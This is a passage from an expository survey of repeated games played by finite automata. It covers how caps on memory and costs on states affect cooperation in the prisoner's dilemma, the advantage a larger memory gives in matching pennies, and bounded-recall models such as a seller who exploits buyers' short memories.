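Each extra action in a card doubles the number of possible cards, so doubling the cap allows one more action. A cap of T^k therefore calls for a card of at most about k × log2 T actions. For T = 1,000 and a cap of a billion states, that is 30 actions, and the opening takes 60 rounds. The opening takes up a smaller share of the game as T grows, so the average payoff can approach 3. This works for any subexponential cap, meaning one that grows more slowly than any exponential function of T.

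When the cap is exponential in T, the card takes up a fixed share of the game. With a cap of 2^(T/10), the card has roughly T/10 actions and the opening takes a fifth of the rounds. Players average 2 points per round during the opening, so their overall average payoff is at most 2.8, however long the game is.

Golbeck reports that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 1994 that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c, depending on ε, such that capping just one of the two machines at 2^(cT) states or fewer is enough for an equilibrium in which both players average within ε of 3. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, they also showed that if both machines may have 2^(T − 1) or more states, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

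The threshold of 2^(T − 1) comes from counting states in the proof that players who know which round is last never cooperate in equilibrium. If k is the last round with any cooperation, a player who cooperates in that round does better by defecting from then on. A machine that does this plays as before through round k − 1 and then defects. For each of the first k − 1 rounds, it needs at most one state per possible history of the opponent's actions, which adds up to 1 + 2 + … + 2^(k − 2) = 2^(k − 1) − 1 states. One more state for defecting brings the total to at most 2^(k − 1). Since k is at most T, the total never exceeds 2^(T − 1), so with caps at least that large no equilibrium includes cooperation.

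The threshold is 512 states for ten rounds and about 6 × 10^29 for a hundred. No real device has a memory that large, so Neyman can describe the caps that allow cooperation as "possibly very large".

Cooperation in every round needs a much lower cap. Once one player has T states, that player can gain by defecting in the last round against an opponent who always cooperates. Equilibria can then come close to full cooperation but never reach it.

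Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* contains a more general theorem. For the prisoner's dilemma, it requires only that the smaller of the two caps grow without limit, but subexponentially, as T grows. The larger cap can be any size. The set of equilibrium payoffs then converges to the set of average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in endless play. Neyman's 1998 article *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* has a similar result for two-player games in general.

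The equilibria therefore include mutual defection and very lopsided bargains as well as mutual cooperation. The cap explains how cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game of known length, but it does not explain why players would choose that equilibrium over the others.

The results also concern long games, since Neyman's T0 may be large and short games leave little room for strings. In a ten-round game, cards of two actions take up four rounds before any cooperation starts. Rubinstein's version works with ten rounds because the messages don't use up any rounds of the game. Many experiments with people use games of about ten rounds, so the string mechanism is a doubtful explanation of behavior in them.

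### Misread actions, random machines and other designs

These equilibria assume that each player sees exactly what the other did. Suppose that in the 1,000-round example each player misreads the other's action with probability 1/1,000 in every round. The chance that both read everything correctly is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. Otherwise, at least one player sees a deviation that never happened and defects until the end. The punishment has to be this severe because a milder one would let a player skip some of the memory work.

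Errors also reduce the payoffs of simple machines, though less. If one of two tit-for-tat players misreads a C as a D, they take turns defecting and average 2 points per round until another error breaks the pattern. Another two-state strategy, win-stay lose-shift, recovers on its own. It repeats its last action after earning 3 or 4 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. After one misreading, one player defects alone, then both defect, and then both cooperate again.

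Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, studied infinitely repeated games played by machines that sometimes receive a wrong signal. When the machines are limited to two states, win-stay lose-shift is essentially the only equilibrium strategy that leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Win-stay lose-shift also sustains cooperation in equilibrium in error-free games of known length when both caps are between 2 and T − 1. Against this strategy, a player who defects before the last round loses least by defecting twice in a row, which earns 4 + 1 points instead of 3 + 3. That loses one point, and defecting in the last round gains at most one. So a player can again come out ahead only by defecting in the last round alone, which takes T states. With low caps, then, players can choose an equilibrium that forgives mistakes. The string exchange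 has no obvious forgiving version, since its purpose is to catch every wrong action.

A low cap on states may fail to sustain cooperation if machines can move between states at random. Suppose a nine-state machine plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat. It cooperates in its first eight states and defects for good once it reaches the ninth. After every round, it flips a coin to decide whether to move to the next state. It reaches the ninth state in round 9 with probability 1/256, which loses it one point, and in round 10 with probability 4/256, which gains it one point. Otherwise it cooperates throughout. The average gain is only 3/256 of a point, but that is enough to break the equilibrium. A two-state machine cannot do this, since it is never more likely to start defecting in the last round than in the round before.

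Neyman wrote that the equilibrium he had constructed for two-player games of known length still seems to hold when players may use machines whose actions or transitions are random, under the same caps.

Other researchers changed the kind of machine. Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that cooperation persists when the players use Turing machines of limited size, according to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026). A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a general computer. Unlike a finite automaton, it can write on an unlimited tape. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses a finite automaton and the other a perceptron, a simple unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Each type of machine can play some strategies that the other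 can't, and the two players can still cooperate in nearly every round.

Two papers by Urbano and Hernandez make the exchange of strings more efficient. *Communication and Automata* (2001) uses strings that look random but follow a rule, and the smallest set of messages sufficient for the whole procedure. *Codification schemes and finite automata* (2006) applies coding theory, the mathematics of representing information in short strings, to improve the bounds on machine size in Neyman's 1998 results. These papers show that the mechanism does not depend on one particular choice of strings, though it still relies on players filling each other's memory.

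Recent work has moved away from caps on memory. The 2026 paper on thresholds instead penalizes players for each state, as did *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008). In the 2008 paper, a penalty for memory makes tit-for-tat an equilibrium in games of known length without any exchange of strings.

### Whether this explains why people cooperate

People in experiments cooperate to some extent in games of known length. Neyman offers a way to account for this that still assumes players maximise their payoffs and adds only a limit on the complexity of their strategies. He says he does not consider this limit better than other ways of restricting strategies, each of which has its advantages and disadvantages.

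One objection is that the theorem depends on a limit that players would like to escape. Yue and Mengrui's lecture slides *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, which take their title from the 1994 paper, call the result "fragile" because a player with a larger machine could earn more. In the 1,000-round example, that player would earn one extra point. If only one player had a larger machine, Neyman's later theorem would still allow equilibria close to full cooperation, because a cap on the other player is enough. If both could expand their machines without limit, cooperation would disappear. A cap is therefore a better model of a fixed mental limit than of a resource that players can buy more of.

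*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the main drawback of automaton models is that they usually reach cooperation by "exhausting" the machine, with a pattern so complicated that following it takes all of the machine's capacity. In the string exchange, cooperation is then a side effect of an artificial task. The players would cooperate just as well without the exchange if they could trust each other not to count the rounds, and its only purpose is to leave them too little capacity to count.

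Rubinstein has a similar complaint. He finds it artificial that players use their actions to encode messages, which is why he added separate messages to the stopping game. He admires the strategic idea but disputes the claim that it resolves the paradox. In his view, people would not stop the game in round 1 even if they had enough time and ability to analyse it, and even if T were small. If so, being too busy to count cannot explain why they continue. He is equally unimpressed by the solution for low caps, which he thinks amounts to saying that the paradox goes away for players who cannot count to T.

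Rubinstein also discusses an explanation that does not involve machines, the economist Roy Radner's proposal from the 1970s that players change their behaviour only when the gain exceeds some amount ε. Someone who ignores gains of one point would not defect in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. But the same ε would also justify cooperating in a one-round game, where defecting against a cooperator again gains one point. Rubinstein regards this as a reason to reject the explanation.

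His own explanation is that people do not naturally reason by induction. Mathematicians routinely prove a statement for the last case and carry it back step by step, but people playing a game use other procedures. He thought finding out what those procedures are was one of the more exciting tasks for research. Simon also wanted theory to describe such procedures, and a cap on states does not describe them. In the 1,000-round example, a player who picks the best machine must work out the opponent's whole mixture of 64 cards and compare every machine of up to 3,776 states against it, which takes far more calculation than counting to 1,000.

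## What a larger memory is worth against a smaller one

The results on cooperation mostly compared the players' caps with the number of rounds, but how the caps compare with each other also matters. In the early 1950s engineers played tic-tac-toe on the SEAC, an early American computer, and the mathematician Alan Hoffman wondered how game theorists would treat a fair game that becomes unfair because the players' programs limit them. Neyman heard this from Hoffman in 1983 and posed the problem that the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath then solved.

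Matching pennies shows the effect clearly, because a predictable player loses. Suppose two players repeat the game forever, and the loser of each round gives the winner 1 point. Player 2 wins when the coins match, and player 1 wins when they differ. Player 1's machine may have at most m1 states and player 2's at most m2, where m2 > m1. Without these limits, each player would choose heads or tails at random every round and average 0. These machines cannot randomize during play, but a player can pick a machine at random before play starts. How far above 0 can the extra states raise player 2's average?

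### Too few states to follow a random sequence

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that player 2's advantage disappears as the caps m1 and m2 grow, provided m2 is subexponential in m1. For example, m2 can be a polynomial in m1, such as its square or cube.

Player 1 needs only a simple plan. Before the game, they toss a coin m1 times and write down the results. Their machine then plays this sequence repeatedly, using one state for each toss, whatever the opponent does.

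Suppose m1 = 1,000 and m2 = 1,000,000, and divide the game into blocks of 1,000 rounds, so that each block contains the whole sequence once. Player 2's machine begins each block in one of its million states. From any given state, it wins each round with probability one half, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones. The chance that it wins 600 or more of the 1,000 rounds is about 1.4 in ten billion, so the chance that any of the million states does this is at most about 1 in 7,000. If none does, player 2 wins fewer than 600 rounds in every block, however long the game lasts, and averages less than 0.2 points per round.

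The sequence repeats every 1,000 rounds, but player 2's machine has too few states to record it, since there are 2^1000 possible sequences. As the sequence gets longer, a lucky starting state becomes exponentially rarer, so player 2 would need exponentially more states to compensate. The sequence must be drawn at random, because player 2 needs only 1,000 states to match any sequence it knows in advance.

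A player with a much larger memory doesn't need to draw its strategy at random. Neyman shows that if m1 × log m1 is negligible compared with m2, there is a fixed sequence of m2 heads and tails against which no machine with m1 states does noticeably better than chance. One sequence can work against all these machines because there are so few of them.

### A machine that searches

If m2 is exponentially larger than m1, player 2 can win nearly every round. Neyman's chapter describes a machine that does this, even against machines that react to their opponent. Its states form a table with many rows and m1 columns. Before the game, player 2 fills the table with random guesses about player 1's coins and picks a random "return column" for each row. The machine starts at the left end of the first row and follows these rules:

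1. Show the coin that the current cell guesses, which wins the round if the guess is right.
2. After a right guess, move one column to the right. From the last column, jump to the row's return column.
3. After a wrong guess, go to the start of the next row.

Suppose player 1's machine has ten states. The ten guesses are all right with probability 1/1,024. As long as they are right, the two coins match, so the next state of player 1's machine depends only on its current state. It has only ten states, so by the eleventh round it must be in a state it was in during an earlier round. With probability at least 1/10, the return column is the column for that earlier round. Both machines are then back in a pair of states they have been in before, so play repeats and player 2 wins every round for ever.

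Each row therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/10,240. With K × 10,240 rows, the table has K × 102,400 states, and the chance that every row fails is about e^(−K). For K = 5, the table has 512,000 states and the failure rate is 0.7%. Most wrong rows end after a round or two, so the search takes roughly 20,000 rounds on average, which makes no difference to a long-run average.

In general, the machine needs K × m1² × 2^m1 states against an opponent with m1 states. For the same failure rate, that is about 2 billion states against a 20-state opponent and about 6 × 10^34 against a 100-state opponent, so in practice the machine is a threat only to very small players.

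### Why this matters for cooperation

The folk theorem allows any agreement that gives each player at least what they could secure under punishment, and that amount can depend on the relative sizes of the players' memory limits.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a larger memory cannot guarantee a player an average payoff above 1, because the one-state machine that always defects holds every opponent to at most that. This is why Neyman's theorem on cooperation in long games could place no limit on the larger of the two players' memory caps.

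In other games, a punisher has to be unpredictable. Suppose matching pennies has a third action, sharing. If both players share, each gets 0.5, and if only one does, that player loses 1 point to the other. When the caps are similar, sharing in every round is an equilibrium, because a player who stops sharing faces a random sequence of heads and tails and averages about 0.

If player 2 has more than 3^m1 states, the equivalent threshold for three actions, it can stop sharing, learn to predict player 1 and win a point in nearly every round. Player 1 has no punishment that prevents this. By a folk theorem in Neyman and Spencer (2008), *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, the only equilibrium payoffs left as the caps grow are close to 1 for player 2 and −1 for player 1. The players can therefore no longer sustain the agreement to share, although both would average more than 0 under it.

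### Between the two results

Neither result covers caps such as m2 = 2^(m1/2), which are exponential but too small for the search. In 1997 Neyman conjectured that if m2 grows like 2^(R × m1) for a fixed R, the average payoff converges to a limit, and that this limit changes continuously with R except possibly at one value.

Neyman and Spencer showed that there is no jump at R = 1, where player 2 becomes able to predict everything. With about 1.999^m1 states, player 2 wins nearly every round. They left open what happens with fewer states.

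More is known when player 1 only repeats a cycle and ignores the opponent, as in Ben-Porath's proof. Neyman's *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* (2006) gives a formula for the limit in every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Peretz's *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata* (2013) states it for matching pennies as H(δ) = 1 − R, where δ is the share of rounds that player 2 loses. H(δ) = −δ log2 δ − (1 − δ) log2(1 − δ) is the entropy, or unpredictability in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.

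The formula comes from the theory of data compression. Player 2 cannot store player 1's exact sequence but can store a similar one from a shorter list. For example, seven tosses can come out in 128 ways, but a well-chosen list of 16 sequences always includes one that differs from the actual tosses in at most one place. A player who stores the closest entry mispredicts one toss in eight on average. Longer sequences allow more efficient lists, and the formula gives the lowest error rate that can be approached as the sequences get longer.

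| Player 2's states | Rounds player 2 wins | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(m1/10) | 68% | 0.37 |
| 2^(m1/4) | 79% | 0.57 |
| 2^(m1/2) | 89% | 0.78 |
| 2^(9 × m1/10) | 99% | 0.97 |

Player 1 can always ignore the opponent, so player 2 cannot do better than this when player 1 may also use machines that react. Neyman and Spencer left open whether reacting would help player 1.

### How long a small player stays unpredictable

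The number of different small machines limits how long a much larger player can take to gain the upper hand. *The complexity of interacting automata* (Gossner, Hernández and Peretz, 2016) counts fewer than 2^58 strategies with ten states or fewer. An opponent with unlimited memory can list them all, cross off those that do not fit the play so far, and show the coin that most of the remaining strategies would show next. Every round this opponent loses removes at least half of the list, so it loses at most 57 rounds in an endless game.

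The number of strategies with n states grows roughly like n^n, so the number of halvings grows like n log n. According to Neyman and Spencer, *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) showed that an unrestricted opponent wins nearly every round when the game is much longer than n log n rounds. Neyman had conjectured this in 1997, along with the converse, that the player with n states can hold the opponent to about 0 in games much shorter than n log n rounds. The converse was still a conjecture in 2008.

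The random cycle protects the small player for n rounds, since every toss in the first cycle is new. To last longer, a machine has to react to its opponent. Gossner and colleagues show that a machine with n states can produce random-looking play for about n log n rounds if it receives a suitable input, which can repeat with a period of only about log n. But in matching pennies the opponent supplies the input and has no reason to make it suitable.

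A player who merely repeats a cycle can be beaten much sooner. Peretz describes a machine of the size in the formula above that settles into its final pattern of play within about 4n rounds against any cycle of at most n tosses, even when the cycle's length is unknown. An earlier design by Neyman took a number of rounds proportional to n log n and required the machine to be chosen at random.

### Remembering only the last few rounds

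In a model of bounded recall, a player's action depends only on what both players did in the last k rounds. When each player has two actions, there are 4^k possible records of k rounds, so a machine with 4^k states can play any such strategy. But some strategies that a small machine can play require a long recall. A repeating cycle of eight heads followed by eight tails takes 16 states and requires a recall of eight rounds, because after seven heads in a row the next coin depends on the coin before those seven. The cycle HHHHTHHTTHTHTTTT, a de Bruijn sequence, also takes 16 states but requires a recall of only four, because each of the 16 possible strings of four coins occurs in it exactly once.

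Ehud Lehrer proved the counterpart of Ben-Porath's theorem for bounded recall in 1988. He showed that a longer recall gains almost nothing in matching pennies if it is subexponential in the shorter one, because the player with the shorter recall can repeat a random cycle much longer than that recall. Suppose player 1 remembers 100 rounds and repeats a sequence of a million random tosses. The chance that any string of 100 tosses occurs twice in it is less than one in 10^18, so player 1 can almost certainly tell the next toss from the last 100. An opponent who remembers 1,000 rounds corresponds to a machine with at most 4^1000 states, which is far too few to record a million tosses. By the argument used for Ben-Porath's theorem, this opponent almost certainly wins less than 53% of the rounds. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for the value of recall in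 games of this kind, as a function of the two recalls and the number of rounds.

No fixed recall is enough against an opponent who remembers everything, because it allows only finitely many strategies and the opponent can eventually identify the one in use. Neyman and Okada's *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (2009) studies a player whose recall grows during the game. Remembering a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the rounds played so far is enough, if the constant is large enough. For instance, a window of 2 × log2 t coin tosses can take t² forms, so it can tell t different rounds apart. The window covers a tiny and shrinking share of the past, but if the constant is too small, the player is as predictable as one with fixed recall.

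Memory has another use when there are three players. Suppose each shows a coin, and player 3 loses a point whenever all three coins are the same. If players 1 and 2 toss independently, player 3 loses a quarter of a point per round on average. If they could always show the same random side, player 3 would lose half a point. They can coordinate in this way without secret messages if they both remember past events that player 3 has forgotten. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) shows that the amount of coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of their recall to player 3's. Player 3 therefore does not need an exponentially longer recall to be nearly safe. A recall 1,000 times longer than theirs is enough if the constant of proportionality is not large.

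### A seller who exploits short memories

One extra round of recall can be valuable when neither player chooses at random. *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) studies matching pennies between two players who fix whole sequences in advance. The player with the shorter recall chooses second and knows the other's sequence. If their recalls are equal, the second player can match every coin. If the first player remembers three rounds and the second two, the first can still win 3 rounds in 7. As both recalls grow, one extra round is enough to bring the first player's share of wins close to half.

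Michele Piccione and Rubinstein used a similar gap in a 2003 model of a seller, which Rubinstein illustrates with a numerical example. Two buyers each want a service every day. It is worth 6 to buyer 1 and 4 to buyer 2, and each visit to the seller costs 3. Buyers see the day's price only on arrival, so they make the trip if the service is worth at least 3 plus the price they expect. Buyer 1 predicts the price from the last three prices and buyer 2 from the last four.

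The seller's best constant price is 3, which attracts only buyer 1 and earns 3 a day. A price of 1 attracts both buyers but earns only 2 a day. The seller can do better with a 16-day cycle that follows the de Bruijn sequence above, charging 5 for each H and 1 for each T. The price is then 5 on days 1 to 4, 6, 7, 10 and 12, and 1 on the other eight days.

Every sequence of three prices occurs twice in the cycle, once followed by a 5 and once by a 1. Buyer 1 therefore always expects an average price of 3, comes every day and pays 3 on average. Every sequence of four prices occurs only once, so buyer 2 always knows the next price and comes only on the eight days when it is 1, paying 0.5 a day on average. The seller earns an average of 3.5 a day.

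Both buyers are indifferent about the trips they make, but the scheme doesn't depend on that. If the seller lowers both prices by 0.1, the buyers strictly prefer to come and the seller still earns 3.35.

If buyer 1 could remember four prices rather than three, this buyer would come only on the cheap days and gain 2 on each, or 1 a day on average, instead of nothing. In matching pennies, having a recall of 1,000 instead of 100 made little difference because the tosses were random and the cycle was too long for either player to learn. Here the seller wants buyer 2 to learn the cycle, and so chooses one whose pattern only someone who remembers four prices can see.

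The extra profit depends on the buyer with the higher valuation having the shorter memory. If the buyers' memories were swapped, buyer 2 would never come and buyer 1 would come only on the cheap days, so the same cycle would earn the seller 0.5 a day. If both buyers remembered the same number of prices, no cycle would earn more than charging a constant price of 3.

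## A cost on memory and the loss of unused threats

Under a cap on machine size, a player loses nothing by keeping states that never come into use, as long as the machine stays within the limit. Rubinstein's 1986 paper dropped this assumption. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, each with a machine of any finite size. Every state slightly lowers its owner's payoff in every round, whether or not the machine ever enters it.

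Rubinstein then made the fee infinitely small. A player prefers the machine with the higher long-run average payoff, whatever its size. If two machines earn the same average, the player prefers the smaller one. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters agree. The fee applies to running a machine but not to finding the best one.

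A tie-breaker like this may look harmless, but it removes most of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

### The state that never comes into use

Two grim players cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters its defecting state. Each player averages 3, the most anyone can average against grim. A player who switches to always cooperating still averages 3 but uses one state instead of two, so grim against grim is no longer an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat against itself is not an equilibrium either, for the same reason.

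Cooperation then breaks down, because only the threat of that second state kept the other player from defecting. Against a machine that always cooperates, the best response is to always defect, which earns 4 in every round and needs one state. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since no machine has fewer than one state.

Rubinstein likened the loss of unused threats to the way institutions, organisations and human abilities tend to decay when nobody uses them regularly. The analogy makes a cost on memory more plausible. But a player who drops the punishment state also gives up the threat that protects a good bargain, and a player using the grim strategy could see that with any foresight.

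### A test in every round

Rubinstein required a semi-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player wants to change machines at any point in the match. A player wants to change if, with both machines starting from the states they have reached, another machine would earn a higher average against the opponent's, or the same average with fewer states. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player wants to change before round 1.

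The name refers to subgame perfect equilibrium, but this test covers only situations that the two machines reach. Changing machines is also not a move in the game. The test is whether a player would want to change, and in equilibrium neither does.

A state that a machine uses only in the opening rounds fails this test, as an unused state does, because the player would drop it after those rounds. Every state in a semi-perfect equilibrium must therefore recur forever. Players can still punish each other, but only with states that they also use in ordinary play.

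### What the cycle looks like

Any two machines eventually repeat a cycle. Rubinstein proved that in a semi-perfect equilibrium this cycle has two properties:

- Neither machine enters the same state twice within a cycle.
- When one player changes action from one round to the next, so does the other.

To see why the first holds, suppose player 1's machine is in the same state in rounds 5 and 8 of a longer cycle. Player 2 can make it repeat rounds 5 to 7 forever by repeating their own actions from those rounds. Player 2 can also skip those rounds by playing their round 8 action in round 5 and continuing from there. If player 2's average payoff in rounds 5 to 7 is higher than in the whole cycle, player 2 gains by repeating them, and if it is lower, player 2 gains by skipping them. In equilibrium the two averages must therefore be equal.

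But then player 2 can earn that average with a three-state machine that plays only those rounds. The old machine has at least four states. Its states in rounds 5 and 8 must differ, because otherwise both machines would be back where they were in round 5 and the whole cycle would last only three rounds. Rubinstein's proof picks the shortest loop of this kind, which guarantees that the states in between differ too. So player 2 would switch to the smaller machine, and the pair is not an equilibrium.

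For the second property, suppose player 1 repeats C, C, C, D while player 2 repeats C, C, D, C, which gives each an average of 2.5. Player 1 cooperates three times in a row but needs only one state to do so, because the machine can stay in that state while player 2 cooperates and move on when player 2 defects. Rubinstein compares this to two paratroopers, one of whom must jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second can stop counting, watch the first and jump right after.

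In the prisoner's dilemma, the second property leaves only two patterns. If both players always change actions together, they can alternate between both cooperating and both defecting, or they can take turns as the lone defector. A cycle never mixes the two patterns.

### Why steady cooperation fails

In one repeating cycle, both players cooperate in some rounds and both defect in the rest. Player 2's machine uses every one of its states, so each state belongs to one round of the cycle. If player 1 defects in a cooperative round, player 2's machine can only move to the state for some round of the cycle. That move hurts player 1 only if it skips rounds with above-average payoffs.

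There is always a cooperative round after which player 2's machine cannot punish a defection. The running total of player 1's payoffs, each measured relative to the cycle's average, returns to the same level after every cycle, so it has a peak. Any stretch of rounds starting just after the peak gives player 1 an average payoff no higher than the cycle's. Player 1 can defect in the round that reaches the peak, get 4 instead of 3, continue the cycle from whatever state player 2's machine has moved to, and do the same at the next peak.

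For example, suppose the players repeat a cycle in which they cooperate twice and then defect once, for an average of 2⅓. The peak comes in the second round. If player 1 defects there and player 2's machine continues through the cycle, player 1 earns 3, 4 and 1, an average of 2⅔. If the machine returns to its first-round state instead, player 1 averages 3½, and if it stays in its second-round state, player 1 averages 4. Steady cooperation is the extreme case, because its cycle lasts one round and player 2's machine has only one state, which always cooperates.

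This argument does not apply when the players take turns defecting, because a player whose running total is at its peak has just defected alone and has no better action to switch to.

The payoffs in the turn-taking pattern always add up to 4 per round. Both players must average more than 1, because anyone who averages 1 or less could do at least as well with the one-state machine that always defects. So a semi-perfect equilibrium gives either 1 each or a point on the line between (4, 0) and (0, 4) at which both players get more than 1. Rubinstein showed that players can reach every such point with rational weights. If player 1 is the lone defector in two rounds out of three, for instance, the averages are 2⅔ and 1⅓. (The payoffs in the 1986 paper are all one point lower, which does not affect the argument.)

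Rubinstein contrasted this with earlier work by Radner and the mathematician Stephen Smale. They had used limits on rationality to explain cooperation, but in the 1986 model such a limit rules cooperation out.

### Taking turns and showing off

Rubinstein later illustrated the theory with two pairs of machines. In the first, which he calls Give and Take, both players use the same two states.

| State | Action | Next state |
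|---|---|---|
| Take | D | Give if the other player cooperates, otherwise Take |
| Give | C | Take, whatever the other player does |

Player 1 starts in Take and player 2 in Give, so they take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and each averages 2. A player who refuses to cooperate when their turn comes leaves the other in Take and earns 1 per round from then on. The threat requires no extra state, because each player already uses Take in every other round. Each player needs both states, since always defecting would average 1 against this machine and always cooperating would average 1.5. The pair of machines is a semi-perfect equilibrium.

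In the second pair, both players start in the first of these states.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Showoff | D | Cooperative if the other player defects, otherwise Showoff |
| Cooperative | C | Showoff if the other player defects, otherwise Cooperative |

Both players defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on, averaging 3. Their machine plays win-stay lose-shift but opens with defection, so a later defection earns at most 5 points over two rounds instead of 6. Always defecting against this machine averages 2.5. Always cooperating averages 0, because the other player never leaves the Showoff state. Each player therefore needs both states, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium even though players prefer the smaller machine when payoffs tie.

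This pair of machines fails the 1986 test in round 2 because neither machine enters Showoff again from then on. So either player would prefer to switch to a machine that always cooperates, and the other player would then do better by defecting.

The right test depends on what a state represents. A firm can disband a department that has served its purpose, as the semi-perfect test assumes. But someone who must write a rule in advance for an agent to follow cannot remove parts of it later, so Nash equilibrium describes that case better.

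### A cross instead of an area

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied the Nash equilibria of this game and of two-player games in general. They also let players weigh payoff against automaton size in ways other than the tie-breaker.

They show that the two machines in an equilibrium have the same number of states. To respond optimally to a machine with m states, a player only needs to track which state that machine is in, and can do so by copying its states and transitions. A best response therefore never needs more than m states, and since this holds for both players, neither machine can be larger than the other.

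The two players' actions also match one to one, so if one player takes the same action in two rounds, the other does too. If one player cooperated in two rounds while the other acted differently in them, the first player could save memory by using one state for both rounds and letting the other's action determine what comes next.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same two patterns remain, but cooperation is now possible after an opening display of punishment. The equilibrium payoffs form a cross. One arm runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and the other runs between (3, 1) and (1, 3), excluding those two endpoints. The folk theorem allows any payoffs in the four-sided area with corners (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1).

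| Average payoffs | Folk theorem | Nash equilibrium with a tie-breaking cost | Semi-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2⅔ and 1⅓ | yes | yes | yes |
| 2½ and 2½ | yes | yes | no |
| 3 and 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 2½ and 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3⅔ and 1 | yes | no | no |

The arms cross at 2 each, and players can reach that point without taking turns. Suppose both defect in rounds 1 to 3, cooperate in round 4 and then repeat rounds 3 and 4 forever, and any unexpected action sends a machine back to its first state. A player who always defects against this machine earns 1, 1, 1 and 4 in every four rounds, an average of 1.75. The machine needs two opening rounds of defection before the repeating part because, with only one, a player could average exactly 2 by always defecting, which takes only one state.

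Rubinstein and Abreu described the effect of the cost as a striking discontinuity, because even an arbitrarily small cost shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs from an area to two lines.

### Foresight and randomness

The argument against grim assumes that players simplify without considering how the other player will respond. Chen (2010) changed this assumption in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* by defining a lean equilibrium, in which the machines form a Nash equilibrium in payoffs alone and no player can switch to a simpler machine without destroying that equilibrium.

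Grim against itself is a lean equilibrium. The only simpler machines have one state. A player who switched to always defect would lose payoff, and one who switched to always cooperate would tempt the other to defect, so neither simplifies and both go on cooperating. Chen's players thus keep an unused threat when dropping it would tempt the other to deviate. Every equilibrium of Rubinstein and Abreu's kind is also lean, but some lean equilibria are not of their kind. Chen's approach assumes that a player will give up a small immediate saving to preserve the other's incentives, which an ordinary best response ignores.

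Letting players choose their machines at random makes an even greater difference. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) let players do this before play and subtracted a positive cost c for each machine state from the average payoff. As c shrinks to zero, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players more than 1 becomes an equilibrium payoff again.

In their construction, play opens with a round of punishment, as in Rubinstein and Abreu's equilibria. The players then go through a long, fixed sequence of actions, pointless in itself, that Hernández and Solan call babbling. After that they repeat a cycle that gives roughly the desired payoffs, reusing some states from the babbling. Each reused state has to accept two different actions from the opponent, one from the babbling and one from the cycle. An opponent who knew which states these were could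 defect there without punishment, but each player picks them at random. Finding them would take a larger machine, and the extra states would cost more than the defection could gain.

This works only if machine size has a real cost and players choose their machines at random. The cross remains if the choice is not random, even when size has a real cost. If the choice is random but size only breaks ties, an opponent would use an enormous machine to find the reused states. Some payoffs off the cross are still possible in that case, at least in other games, but Hernández and Solan did not know the full set. The cross therefore results partly from assuming that each player picks a single machine for certain.

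### Charging for something else

Measures of complexity other than the number of states give very different answers. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, also took into account how closely a player must monitor the opponent. In the version that Rubinstein's book sets as an exercise, players care first about payoff, then about the number of states, and finally about the number of transitions between them.

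In the prisoner's dilemma this leaves only mutual defection in every round. In the Give and Take machines, the Take state has two arrows, one back to itself if the opponent defects and one to Give if the opponent cooperates. In equilibrium the opponent always cooperates at that point, so a player can remove the first arrow and always move to Give. Play does not change, and the machine has one fewer arrow. But the machine no longer responds to the opponent, so the opponent does better by defecting in every round. The same reasoning applies to any equilibrium, since each state needs only one arrow out to follow the expected path. Once neither player monitors the other, each action must be a best response to the other player's action in that round alone.

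Eliaz (2003), in *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts*, placed the cost on a player's forecast of the opponent's strategy instead of on the player's own machine. He imagined an intelligence officer who reports on an enemy's strategy through a long chain of command. A complicated report may arrive garbled, so the officer prefers the simplest one that still leads to the right decision. Eliaz measured a forecast's complexity by the number of transitions between states it describes and by the number of states from which the next state depends on the player's action.

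With this measure, the players of the prisoner's dilemma either both cooperate in every round or both defect in every round. Grim against itself remains an equilibrium because any simpler forecast omits the opponent's reaction. A player with such a forecast would defect, and grim would punish the defection. The players can no longer take turns, which was the only alternative to constant defection in Rubinstein's 1986 result. So a cost on one's own memory makes players drop their threats, while a cost on forecasts can leave the threats in place because the other player needs to know about them.

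Following a 1992 paper by Piccione, Rubinstein proves in his book that the one-to-one match of actions still holds when players weight each round at a fraction δ of the one before. The two pairs of machines above remain equilibria if players are patient enough. The second pair needs δ above 1/2, because defecting earns 4 + δ over two rounds instead of 3 + 3δ. Give and Take needs δ above 1/3.

The result no longer holds, however, if players can use infinite machines. Rubinstein's book credits Neme and Quintas with showing in 1990 that every payoff pair in the folk theorem is then possible again, even though players still prefer fewer states. This is because removing one state from an infinite machine does not make it smaller.

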